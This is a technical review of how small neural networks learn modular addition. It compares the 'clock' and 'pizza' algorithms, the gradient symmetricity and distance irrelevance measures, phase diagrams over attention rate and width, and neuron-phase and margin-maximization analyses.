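A modest D makes this factor vary much less. By direct calculation, it ranges from 0 to 1 when D = 0 but only from about 0.37 to 0.71 when D = 0.37. At that value, the clock formula would explain 98.5% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, very close to what Yip and colleagues measured. The circuit still uses the pizza algorithm, since it adds the points and doubles the angle of their midpoint, but its correct logits depend only weakly on a−b.

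Model A had the same kind of doubled circles, yet its correct logits clearly depended on a−b. A difference in training may explain this. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2 and trained for 20,000 passes over the data, while Yip and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 and 10,000 passes. If weight decay prunes the accompanying circles, as Zhong's group conjectured, those circles should survive better when weight decay is weaker. Neither paper tested this by varying weight decay.

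## What moves a network from clock to pizza: attention, width, depth and chance

Zhong and colleagues tested how attention, width and depth affect the choice of algorithm. They could not take every trained network apart by hand, as they had done with Model A (constant attention, pizza) and Model B (ordinary attention, clock). Instead, they turned two differences between these models into measures that a program can compute for any network, and then trained networks at many different settings. (One sentence of their paper swaps the names of the two models, but Model A is the pizza.)

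### Gradient symmetricity

The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the list of rates at which the logit changes as each entry of the embedding changes. Write g_a for the gradient of Q(a, b, c) with respect to E_a, and g_b for the gradient with respect to E_b. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity of the two:

s = average over triples (a, b, c) of (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| |g_b|).

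The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way. To save time, Zhong and colleagues averaged it over 100 random triples for each network.

A pizza network adds the embeddings before it does anything else, so a small change to E_a has the same effect as the same change to E_b, and the gradient similarity s is 1. In an ideal clock with one frequency, s is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. The average is also zero with several equally strong frequencies. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%, so Model B is far from a pizza on this measure, but it doesn't match an ideal clock either.

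For constant attention, the architecture almost guarantees a high score. Let x_a and x_b be the vectors for the two tokens and M the combined matrix of the heads. The neurons then receive

x_b + M(x_a + x_b).

Only the first term, which comes from the skip connection, treats the two numbers differently. Without it, the gradients would be identical whatever the network had learned. Yip and colleagues' networks lacked this term because their last token was an equals sign, so the skip connection carried neither number. A score near 1 at constant attention is therefore weak evidence of which output the network computes.

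### Distance irrelevance

The other measure looks only at the correct logits, L(a, b) = Q(a, b, a+b). For each difference d, it takes the standard deviation of the correct logits over the p pairs with that difference. It then averages these p values and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs:

q = [average over d of std(L(a, a+d) over all a)] / std(L(a, b) over all a and b).

If the correct logit depends only on a−b, pairs with the same difference have the same logit and q is 0. If the logit does not depend on a−b, q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. By the definition of q, a−b can account for at most 1−q² of the variance in the correct logits, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B.

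| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.334 | 0.85 |
| Ideal clock | 0 | undefined |

For the ideal clock, q is undefined because the correct logit is the same for every pair, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. A real clock network's score therefore depends on its imperfections. Model B scores high because its correct logits vary for reasons other than a−b.

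Because q is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how much the correct logits vary. A low q shows only that a−b is the main source of that variation. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the doubled frequencies make the factor much more even than a pure pizza's. Both factors depend only on a−b, so both idealized outputs give q = 0, yet the clock formula fits that network's logits better.

When the two measures disagree, Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance to identify a pizza and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. So a network with symmetric gradients and high distance irrelevance would be neither a clock nor a typical pizza. In the experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance nearly always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1, and most networks with circular embeddings were clearly either clocks or pizzas.

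### The sweep over attention and width

In the main experiments, Zhong and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the pairs modulo 59 for 20,000 steps, each using the whole training set. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2. They kept only the runs that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, which most did.

In one set of one-layer runs, the width was 128 and each network had an attention rate drawn at random between 0 (constant attention) and 1 (ordinary attention). In another, they also drew the width at random between 32 and 512, on a logarithmic scale. A third set had two to four layers at width 128. (Yip and colleagues describe the attention-rate scale the wrong way round, with 0 for ordinary attention.)

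At width 128, networks with low attention rates learned the pizza algorithm and those with high attention rates learned the clock algorithm, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition occurred at higher attention rates. Plotting the runs by attention rate and width produces what physicists call a phase diagram, a map of the conditions under which each state occurs.

To draw the boundaries, Zhong and colleagues labelled the runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. They then fitted the lines by logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a label changes with the settings. They describe the boundary as almost linear. A standard logistic regression on two variables always produces a straight line in the coordinates it uses, so the evidence for linearity is how closely the runs follow that line.

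The distance irrelevance cut-off of 0.6 is also somewhat arbitrary. Elsewhere in their paper, Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks, so a network at 0.5 would be in the clock range but on the pizza side of the cut-off. At 0.6, a−b explains at most 64% of the variance in the correct logits, leaving at least 36% unexplained.

The paper's introduction describes the change as sharp, but its discussion of the results describes a continuous change that suggests intermediate networks. Both descriptions may be right if the change is quick but not instantaneous. Either way, a fitted boundary doesn't mean that every network on one side of it uses the same algorithm.

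### Why width would favour the pizza

Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary between the clock and the pizza by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. At lower attention rates, the linear layers are more prominent relative to attention, and networks learn the pizza instead of the clock. Widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention, because each attention weight remains a single number at any width.

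Every network had four attention heads. With two tokens, each head has one free weight at the position where the network makes its prediction, so attention has four free weights for each input pair, whatever the width. The number of neurons grows with width, from 128 at width 32 to 2,048 at width 512.

This explanation fits the direction of both trends, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. The embeddings, the vectors inside each head and the layer of neurons all grew together, while the number of heads stayed the same. Varying the number of heads at a fixed width would be a better test. If the explanation is right, extra heads should allow the clock to appear at lower attention rates.

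This also explains only a tendency, because a network with ordinary attention can still give both tokens equal weight and use the pizza algorithm.

### A pizza with full attention

If the boundary keeps moving towards higher attention rates as width increases, very wide networks should sometimes learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention (an attention rate of 1). Zhong and colleagues tested this by training transformers of width 1,024, twice the largest width in the sweep, at that rate. After several tries, they found one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Both values are close to Model A's.

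This result supports the diagram by confirming an extrapolation that would otherwise seem odd. It also rules out the simple rule that ordinary attention leads to the clock. It is harder to say how much we can learn from it about chance, because the paper doesn't report the number of tries or how the others turned out. They might have been clocks or might have failed the test for circular embeddings.

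The main sweep doesn't measure the effect of chance well either. Each run had its own randomly drawn settings and starting weights, so differences between neighbouring runs may reflect either or both. Measuring how often a given architecture learns the pizza algorithm would require training many networks that differ only in their random starting weights, at several points near the boundary. The paper's abstract lists initialization among the things that can change the algorithm, but the sweep doesn't quantify its effect.

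### Possible hybrids

A network with several circles does not have to use the same algorithm on all of them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near the boundary might use the clock on some principal components and the pizza on others. Both measures combine all the circles, so they can show that a network is intermediate but not why.

Model B's intermediate gradient symmetricity of 33.36% could arise in at least two ways. A network with one pizza circle and two ideal clock circles, all with equally large gradients, would score one third. So could a network whose three circles each combine some multiplication by attention with some plain addition. Circle isolation favours the second explanation for Model B, because when Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles, the correct logits followed a+b and none of the circles looked like a pizza.

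A better candidate for a hybrid is the network in which Nanda's group found that attention multiplied at only two of five key frequencies. Its logits still looked much like a clock's at all five, so a network may be a hybrid in how it combines the numbers but not in its logits.

### Depth and the runs outside the diagram

The phase diagram includes only networks with circular embeddings. For each of the four largest principal components of the embeddings, Zhong and colleagues computed the share of its squared size that belongs to its strongest frequency. They defined a network's circularity as the average of these four shares and required it to be at least 99.5%. Models A and B both had a circularity of about 99.8%. To meet the threshold, the four shares can fall short of 100% by at most 2 percentage points in total.

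| Layers | Runs with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

These are shares of the runs that reached 100% accuracy, so the diagram omits about two thirds of the successful one-layer runs and about nine tenths of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of the excluded networks to future work. When they plotted all successful one-layer runs, the pattern became noisier.

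The filter could distort the boundary if it removes more networks at some settings than at others. Zhong and colleagues note that non-circular networks also appear at low attention rates, where the diagram shows pizzas. They don't report the share of circular networks at each attention rate, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

The findings on depth mainly concern the embeddings, which were more likely to be non-circular in deeper networks. Some deeper networks still had the pizza's low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity. Relative strength gives no clear prediction here, because each extra layer adds both a round of attention and a layer of neurons. So few deep networks passed the filter that there is little evidence on how depth shifts the balance between clock and pizza.

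Some other changes made little difference. Zhong and colleagues repeated the one-layer experiments with GeLU, a smoother activation function than ReLU, and got very similar results. They did so again when each position had its own embeddings, so that the number 5 had one vector as a and another as b. In that case the two sets of embeddings often lined up to form matching circles. In one example, the circles for the two positions were rotated against each other, and the correct logit peaked at a shifted value of a−b. The transition between clock and pizza therefore does not depend on ReLU or on shared embeddings. (They could not apply the circularity filter to the runs with separate embeddings, because the measure is not defined there.)

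### Networks without attention

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe further experiments that don't fit neatly into an account based on attention. They trained fully connected networks, which have no attention, on the same task. Some networks added the two embeddings before the first layer of neurons, and others concatenated them, placing one vector after the other and giving each its own weights.

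The networks that concatenated were more often non-circular, and their distance irrelevance was generally very high. Their correct logits resembled the clock's pattern after circle isolation but did not match it exactly. So high distance irrelevance can arise even without attention, when the network can treat the two numbers separately before the ReLU.

However, that freedom is not enough. Zhong and colleagues also tried networks that added the embeddings but used a different embedding table for each position, and these behaved roughly like the networks with a shared table. Yet the networks with separate tables can compute exactly the same functions as the concatenating networks. In both designs, each neuron can receive any function of a plus any function of b, because 256 embedding dimensions are more than enough for 59 numbers. The two designs differ only in how they divide these functions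 among their weights, but training led them to different solutions.

Weight decay is a possible reason. When a network adds two embeddings, it can place the circles for a and b in the same plane and use one set of first-layer weights for both. If neurons spread evenly around each circle, direct calculation shows that producing pre-activations of a given size then takes about 29% less squared weight, over the embeddings and the first layer, than with circles in separate planes. When the network concatenates the embeddings, each number has its own first-layer weights, so sharing a plane saves nothing. Adding embeddings whose circles share a plane produces a midpoint, and so a factor that depends on a−b. Nobody has shown that the saving in weight causes the result.

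Adding an extra linear layer and ReLU, for two hidden layers instead of one, also lowered distance irrelevance and made the embeddings more circular. In the two-layer network that Zhong and colleagues examined in detail, removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, from 6.20 · 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 · 10⁻⁷. Without that ReLU, the two final weight matrices can be merged into one, giving a network with a single hidden layer. If this example is typical, the extra layer made the networks more pizza-like by changing which of the available computations training found, not by allowing a new one.

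These comparisons make prediction harder for any theory that considers only what a network can represent, because it would have to treat the separate-table and concatenating networks as the same even though their outputs differ.

### The measures applied again in 2025

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their own networks on addition modulo 59 and computed both measures for four architectures: a transformer with constant attention, a transformer with ordinary attention, a fully connected network with added embeddings, and a fully connected network with concatenated embeddings. They computed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ = 205,379 triples instead of a random 100 (the paper misprints the number as 205,370).

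The larger sample probably matters little. For an ideal clock with three equally strong frequencies, averaging over 100 random triples typically gives an error of about 0.04. An error of that size would make a score like Model B's less precise, but it would not give a clock the score of a pizza.

The fully connected networks were near opposite extremes. Those that added embeddings had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and those that concatenated them had the reverse. The distance irrelevance results agree with those of Zhong and colleagues. The transformers with ordinary attention were spread widely between these extremes. Those with constant attention were closer to the networks that added embeddings, but the two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither measure always distinguished them.

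Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues quantified the overlap with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They applied it to the average and standard deviation of each measure in each network.

| Architectures compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added embeddings | 1.273 | 0.753 |
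| Ordinary attention and added embeddings | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and concatenated embeddings | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated embeddings | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 1.347 | 1.249 |

According to the paper's appendix, the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics. That is a fair description of distance irrelevance, where 0.208 is by far the smallest value in the column, but not of gradient symmetricity. The paper's table labels the gradient symmetricity value of 0.775 a "very strong difference", and using only the averages gives almost the same figure, 0.773.

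The appendix also concludes that both kinds of transformer are far from vector addition, but the numbers for constant attention need careful interpretation. A fully connected network that adds its embeddings has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 1 for every triple, and a constant-attention transformer falls short of 1 only because of its skip connection. The maximum mean discrepancy depends heavily on how much two distributions overlap, so it can be large for two tight clusters that are close together. This may be why the distance between the fully connected network and the constant-attention transformer, 1.273, is larger than the distance between the two kinds of transformer.

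### What the new measurements change

The 2025 experiments tested only attention rates of 0 and 1, so they don't show whether the boundary exists or where it lies. They do provide evidence about the two ends of the diagram, and that evidence weakens one part of the 2023 account more than the other.

The difference in gradient symmetricity remains. But at constant attention the architecture nearly fixes this measure, so much of the difference would appear even if the networks produced similar outputs. The difference does show that many networks with ordinary attention learned to treat the two inputs differently, as their architecture allows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing attention as a weak nonlinearity. In some neurons of the networks with ordinary attention, they found a second-order wave, the kind that multiplication produces, alongside the sum of a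 wave in a and a wave in b.

The two architectures differed much less in distance irrelevance, the measure that Zhong and colleagues treat as decisive for the pizza algorithm. In these networks, the kind of attention therefore poorly predicted how strongly the correct logits depended on a−b. That counts against reading the diagram as a general law in which constant attention gives one output and ordinary attention another.

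It doesn't show that the 2023 measurements were wrong, because the training was different in several ways:

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs for training | 80% | 90% |
| Examples per step | all | 59 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam |
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000025 with ordinary attention, 0.000001 with constant attention |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00075 with ordinary attention, 0.00025 with constant attention |
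| Neurons at embedding size 128 | 512 | 1,024 |

The weight-decay figures are not on the same scale, because AdamW shrinks the weights directly, whereas the penalty in the 2025 networks is added to the gradient, which Adam then rescales. These differences could still matter. If the relative-strength explanation is right, doubling the number of neurons without adding heads should favour the pizza algorithm in networks with ordinary attention. Weaker regularization might preserve the accompanying circles in constant-attention networks and make their outputs more even, as may have happened in the network that Yip and colleagues studied. Both effects would reduce the difference between the two architectures.

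The two kinds of transformer differed in more than attention. Those with ordinary attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight-decay penalty. Some of the remaining gap in gradient symmetricity could come from these settings.

The phase diagram shows tendencies under one training procedure, and only for the minority of networks with clean circles. Within those limits, attention rate and width systematically affect which algorithm a network learns, and a theory should explain why. The position of the boundary probably depends on settings that the diagram holds fixed, such as weight decay and the number of heads.

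### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have repeated the sweep over attention rate and width. In the closest independent work, Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks at constant attention, which is only one end of the sweep's attention range. They found the pizza algorithm's circuit in most of the networks they tested.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, varying the learning rule (the optimizer and the method that assigns each neuron its learning signal). Equalizing the size of the learning signal across neurons raised the effective number of neurons taking part in the first layer from about 154 to about 254. Yet every rule that led to delayed generalization produced the same Fourier computation, and none produced the alternative that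 Zhong and colleagues had reported.

This suggests that the optimizer influences the algorithm less than the architecture does. But the networks received the two numbers as concatenated vectors, and Zhong and colleagues also found very high distance irrelevance with that design. Because the experiment started far from the pizza algorithm, it cannot show whether the optimizer would change which algorithm a transformer learns when it is near the boundary between clock and pizza.

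Other papers use the 2023 networks to argue that the distinction between clock and pizza is misplaced. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* compares neurons from the released Model A with those from a clock network and finds the same kinds of clusters in both. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* claims that the networks converge to one solution "across architectures, seeds, and hyperparameters". These arguments are about what should count as the same algorithm, so they don't replace a new sweep that measures the outputs at intermediate attention rates, with repeated starting weights and without discarding most of the runs. Zhong and colleagues used 226 GPU-days for their whole project and expected a replication to need far fewer.

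## How the phases of the neurons decide the output

In the fully connected networks that concatenated the two embeddings, a−b explained little of the variation in the correct logits, as in a clock network. This is surprising because these networks have no attention that could multiply waves in a by waves in b. A short calculation shows that it can happen because neurons of a single type can produce either the clock output or the pizza output, depending on how their phases for a relate to their phases for b.

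### One type of neuron with two phases

Take neurons of one frequency k, again with w = 2πk/p. A neuron with phase φ for a and phase ψ for b has the output

σ(cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+ψ)),

where σ is the activation function. It adds this value, multiplied by cos(wc+φ+ψ), to the logit for c. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* calls these simple neurons and also gives them an output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases.

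Trained networks follow this sum rule closely. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained fully connected ReLU networks on addition modulo 97, with the two numbers given as concatenated one-hot vectors. Over 15 random starting points, the circular correlation between a neuron's output phase and the sum of its input phases was 0.9986 for neurons with a clear frequency (1 would be a perfect match). If both input phases equal φ, their sum is 2φ, which is the doubling rule that Yip's group found in constant-attention transformers.

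The logit is the sum of the contributions of all the neurons. With many neurons, this sum is close to the number of neurons times the average contribution over the phases, so the output depends on how the phases are distributed.

### Independent phases give the clock output

Suppose first that φ and ψ are independent and that each is uniform over the full circle. Define two new angles, u = wa+φ and v = wb+ψ. Adding a fixed angle to a uniform angle leaves it uniform, so u and v are also independent and uniform, whatever a and b are. The output weight becomes

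cos(wc+φ+ψ) = cos(u+v − w(a+b−c)) = cos(u+v) cos w(a+b−c) + sin(u+v) sin w(a+b−c).

The sine term averages to zero. Replacing u and v with −u and −v leaves the neuron's activation unchanged but reverses the sign of sin(u+v), so the contributions cancel in pairs. What remains is

K cos w(a+b−c), where K is the average of σ(cos u + cos v) cos(u+v).

K does not depend on a, b or c, so this is the clock output. No step used attention or any particular activation function. Each neuron responds most strongly to its own value of a−b, but the neurons together cover all values evenly.

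K is 4/(3π²), about 0.135, for ReLU and ½ for the quadratic activation x². Swaroop derives the ReLU value and credits the construction to Andrey Gromov, who worked it out for quadratic activations in 2023. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states that the same weights are sufficient for a ReLU network to add correctly.

A finite network only approximates the average. A single ReLU neuron's contribution to the correct logit has a standard deviation of 0.48, more than three times its mean. Swaroop built networks for p = 97 directly from the formula, with random phases and frequencies spread over the whole range. Their accuracy on the pairs was 75% with 128 ReLU neurons, 98% with 256, and 99.99% with 512. With the quadratic activation, 128 neurons gave 99.97%.

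The argument also works if the input weights follow any other wave that repeats after a full turn, because the change of variables is the same. This matters for Swaroop's trained networks, whose input weights were close to square waves, switching between one positive and one negative value. With equal phases, square waves would work badly because, by direct calculation, the ReLU output would be zero at every frequency whenever a = b.

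### Activation functions that fail

K is zero if σ is odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), because adding half a turn to both u and v reverses the sign of the activation but leaves cos(u+v) unchanged, so the positive and negative terms cancel in the average. As in the pizza algorithm, only the even part of the activation function contributes to the output. Wang and colleagues reach a similar condition by studying training from small starting weights, where the second-order term of the activation function drives the growth of Fourier features. Because tanh is odd, it has no such term.

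Wang and colleagues found that tanh networks generalized poorly, whereas Swaroop's reached 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. In Swaroop's networks, the output phase either matched the sum of the input phases or differed from it by half a turn.

The constants that Swaroop's neurons add to their inputs may explain both results. A shifted tanh is not odd, so K is nonzero and has opposite signs for positive and negative shifts. Neurons with opposite shifts would therefore need output weights of opposite sign, which is the same as output phases half a turn apart. Wang's networks had no such constants. They also trained with some random labels, so the constants may not be the only reason.

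### Equal phases give the pizza output

Now let ψ = φ, with φ still uniform. The sum-to-product identity turns the pre-activation into

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ).

Put t = w(a+b)/2 + φ, which is again uniform. The output weight is then cos(2t − w(a+b−c)). As before, its sine part averages to zero, which leaves

cos w(a+b−c) times the average of σ(2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos t) cos 2t.

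This time a−b stays inside the activation function after the change of variables, because a single phase can absorb only one combination of a and b, and it absorbs a+b.

For ReLU, this average is the integral of Yip and colleagues again, up to scale, and the result is

(2/(3π)) · |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c),

the pizza output. For the quadratic activation, the result is

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos w(a+b−c).

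Squaring makes the factor more uneven. The best-fitting clock formula explains 67% of the variance of this output, compared with 81% for ReLU.

Equal input phases give a pizza output at each frequency, but adding many frequencies can make the pizza factor hard to see in the correct logits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a network for p = 23 that adds the two inputs before a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has one input phase and an output phase twice as large. The phases are nearly uniform within each frequency, and the neurons cover all 11 frequencies.

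By direct calculation, 11 pizza outputs of equal strength would give a correct logit of 11 when a = b and 6.83 for every other pair. The other pairs all have the same logit because k(a−b) takes every nonzero value modulo p once, up to sign, as k runs through all the frequencies. Transformers with learned embeddings typically use only a few frequencies, so their correct logits vary more across pairs.

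### Between equal and independent

The two cases are ends of a continuous range. Let τ = φ − ψ be a neuron's phase difference. Averaging over ReLU neurons with the same τ gives a pizza output with the factor

|cos((w(a−b)+τ)/2)|.

The shifted pizza factor peaks at w(a−b) = −τ instead of at a = b. A network whose neurons have different values of τ sums these shifted pizza outputs. If τ is uniformly distributed over the circle, the shifted factors average to 2/π for every pair (a, b), and the sum is the clock output. The constants also match, since 2/(3π) times 2/π is 4/(3π²).

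The table gives the combined factor, calculated directly, for several distributions of τ. The last column is the share of the output's variance that the clock formula explains.

| Phase differences τ | Range of the factor | Clock formula explains |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 0 to 1 | 81% |
| Uniform from −45° to 45° | 0.19 to 0.97 | 84% |
| Uniform from −90° to 90° | 0.37 to 0.90 | 92% |
| Half at 0°, half at 180° | 0.50 to 0.71 | 99% |
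| Uniform over the full circle | 0.64 | 100% |

A moderate spread in the phases hardly changes the output, so they don't have to match exactly to produce a pizza output. They also don't have to be fully independent to produce a nearly clock-like output. Two groups of neurons, one with equal phases and one with opposite phases, are enough with ReLU. With the quadratic activation, the same two groups give an exact clock output, because cos² and sin² add up to 1.

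These outputs hold for any architecture whose neurons have this form. Architecture matters because it restricts which phases the neurons can have.

### Adding the embeddings forces the phases to match

If a network adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through one shared linear layer, each neuron receives r · (E_a + E_b), where r is its list of input weights. This is the sum of a wave in a, r · E_a, and a wave in b, r · E_b. If a and b use the same embedding table, the two waves are the same function evaluated at a and at b, so they have the same phase whatever weights the network learns.

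Lemma A.1 of Zhong and colleagues states the same restriction in terms of symmetry. A linear combination of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that doesn't change when x and y swap places must have the form

A(cos x + cos y) + B(sin x + sin y).

Such a sum contains the pizza algorithm's factor, cos((x−y)/2). A cos x + B sin x is a single wave with some phase, and A cos y + B sin y is the same wave in y. The lemma's symmetric functions are therefore exactly the pre-activations with equal phases in x and y.

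The lemma applies to each neuron separately, but a symmetric network can consist of asymmetric neurons. Zhong's group notes in a footnote that |x| + |y| is symmetric as a whole but can equal x − y, which is asymmetric, in some regions. Similarly, most neurons with independent phases treat a and b differently, yet together they produce the clock output, which is unchanged when a and b swap. So the symmetry of addition alone doesn't favour the pizza algorithm.

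### Concatenating leaves the phases free

A network that concatenates the embeddings gives each neuron separate weights for a and b, so φ and ψ can differ. Training could still make the phases match. But in a two-layer network trained on a generalized form of modular addition, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the two input phases are independent and uniform across neurons and that the output phase is their sum. These conditions produce the clock output.

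This explains how the concatenating networks can produce a clock output. The ReLU combines a and b non-additively in every network, and when the phases are free, averaging over neurons can remove the dependence on a−b. No component has to multiply sines by cosines before the ReLU, so a clock output is not evidence that attention has done so.

### Transformers lie in between

In a constant-attention transformer, the phases don't have to match exactly, because the skip connection carries only the last token. With M again for the combined matrix of the heads, a neuron receives

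r · M x_a + r · (M x_b + x_b).

The extra term r · x_b can change the phase and size of the wave in b. If the extra wave is a tenth as large as the main one, it shifts the phase by at most about 6 degrees, which is too little to matter much according to the table. The nearly symmetric gradients of Zhong's Model A also suggest that the skip connection had little effect in that model. The networks of Yip and colleagues lacked the extra term, so their phases match exactly.

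Ordinary attention can leave the phases completely unconstrained, even without multiplying. If one head always attends to the first token and another always attends to the second, the neurons receive separately transformed versions of a and b, because each head has its own matrices. The effect is much like concatenating a and b. These heads' attention weights depend only on position, not on the numbers. Intermediate attention rates also allow this, but the weights on the two tokens are then closer to equal, so separating the numbers takes larger matrices.

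Zhong's attention-rate experiments therefore have two possible explanations. Raising the attention rate makes it easier both to multiply and to give neurons different phases for a and b, and either could move the output towards the clock. The direction of the trend fits both explanations, but measurements of the neurons could distinguish them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found phases close to equal in most neurons of both kinds of transformer, which is evidence against different phases being the usual cause in the networks they trained.

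Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, and it gradually disappeared. This fits both explanations. Attention scores usually start small, so the attention weights are nearly equal at first and the network resembles one with constant attention.

### Four models without attention

The networks without attention are a more direct test of the role of phases. Zhong and colleagues called their four designs α, β, γ and δ, and α′ is the variant of α with separate embedding tables. All had 256-dimensional embeddings and hidden layers but no position vectors. In the table, x_a and x_b are the embeddings, and L₁ is the first linear layer, which includes a constant.

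| Model | Input to the first ReLU | ReLU layers | Phases for a and b | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | L₁(x_a + x_b) | 1 | equal by design | higher than β and γ |
| β | L₁(x_a + x_b) | 2 | equal by design | low |
| γ | L₁(x_a) + L₁(x_b) | 2 | equal by design | low |
| δ | L₁ of x_a and x_b concatenated | 1 | free | very high |
| α′ | L₁(x_a + x_b), separate tables | 1 | free | roughly as α |

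The similar results for β and γ are unsurprising because the two designs can compute the same functions. L₁ is linear, so γ differs from β only in adding the layer's constant twice.

The logit patterns of model δ, the concatenating network, resembled the clock's because its phases were free. The match was not exact, possibly because the phases were not quite uniform or independent.

Both designs force the phases to match, so matching phases alone do not explain the gap between α and β. Distance irrelevance rises when the correct logits vary less with a−b or vary more for other reasons. Doubled frequencies or more frequencies would reduce the variation with a−b, and unevenly spaced phases would add variation with a+b. Zhong et al. suggest that the extra linear layer causes the gap but do not explain how.

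### Learned alignment

Model α′ has separate embedding tables for a and b, so, like model δ, it could have given its neurons different phases for the two inputs and produced the clock output. But its results were roughly the same as those of α, so adding the embeddings does not by itself explain its pizza-like behaviour. Training must have aligned the two tables, though the architecture did not require it.

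The alignment doesn't require φ = ψ. If the two circles lie in the same plane and run in the same direction, but one is rotated by an angle τ relative to the other, every neuron has the same phase difference τ. The network then produces a shifted pizza, whose correct logits still depend on a−b but peak at a nonzero difference.

Zhong and colleagues show this in a transformer with separate embeddings for a and b. In one pair of circles, the points for a = 6 and b = 3 nearly coincide, and the correct logit is close to its maximum there. Moving one place around either circle changes the number by 18, so a difference of 3 corresponds to 10 places (10 × 18 = 180, which is 3 modulo 59). The network learned to put both circles in one plane, but they are rotated relative to each other by about 10/59 of a turn, or 61 degrees, so equal numbers do not line up.

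Model α′ also shows a weakness in gradient symmetricity. Like any fully connected network that adds its embeddings, it scores exactly 1, whatever phases it learns. A version of α′ with the circles for a and b in separate planes could produce a perfect clock output and still score 1, so a high score rules out the clock's way of multiplying coordinates but not the clock's output.

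## What margin maximization proves and what it leaves open

When an architecture leaves a neuron's phases for a and b free, training could make them equal, which gives the pizza output, or spread them out, which gives the clock output. To predict the output, a theory must explain why training would lead to one arrangement rather than the other. One explanation is margin maximization, the principle that training with weak weight decay should end near the network that fits the data with the widest gap between right and wrong answers, relative to the size of its weights. Morwani and colleagues used this principle to prove that a simplified network must have Fourier features. They also proved that this network produces the clock output, but several of the proof's assumptions fail for transformers.

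### Why light weight decay should favour large margins

The margin on an input pair (a, b) is the correct logit minus the largest wrong logit. The network's margin is the smallest of these values over all pairs. Scaling up the weights also scales up the logits, so comparing networks fairly requires scaling their weights to the same overall size. The margin after this scaling is the normalized margin, γ.

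Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, connected this quantity to weight decay. They considered homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by s multiplies every logit by a fixed power of s, say s^ν. If ρ is the size of the weights and λ the strength of the penalty on them, the training loss is roughly

exp(−γρ^ν) + λρ^r,

where r is 2 for ordinary weight decay. Larger weights shrink the first term, the error on the training data, but raise the second. A network with a larger γ reaches the same error with smaller weights. With ν = 3, for example, halving the normalized margin means that the weights must be 26% larger to compensate, which raises an ordinary weight-decay penalty by 59%. Wei and colleagues proved that as λ approaches zero, the normalized margin of the network with the lowest loss approaches the largest possible value.

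The proof's weak point is that it describes the network with the lowest loss, and gradient descent may settle on a different one. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks whose neurons' outputs grow with the square of their weights. In the network that Morwani and colleagues studied, the outputs grow with the cube. For training without any penalty, the general proofs that Morwani and colleagues cite show only that the weights tend towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. This point need not be the global maximum.

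The theorem also describes the limit as λ goes to zero. At any fixed λ, the best network trades some margin for smaller weights, and Zhong and colleagues trained their transformers with a weight decay of 2.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The simplified network has one hidden layer and no attention. It receives a and b as separate one-hot vectors, and each neuron has three lists of p weights: u for a, v for b and z for the candidate answers. The activation function is the square, so the neuron adds

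(u(a) + v(b))² · z(c)

to the logit for c. Neurons have no added constants and share no embedding table, so u and v can be completely different.

Morwani and colleagues measured the size of the weights by the L2,3 norm. They took the ordinary length of each neuron's list of 3p weights, cubed these lengths, added them up and took the cube root. The cube matches the activation function, since doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its contribution to the sum of cubes by eight. Spreading a given output over many neurons instead of one therefore does not increase the norm.

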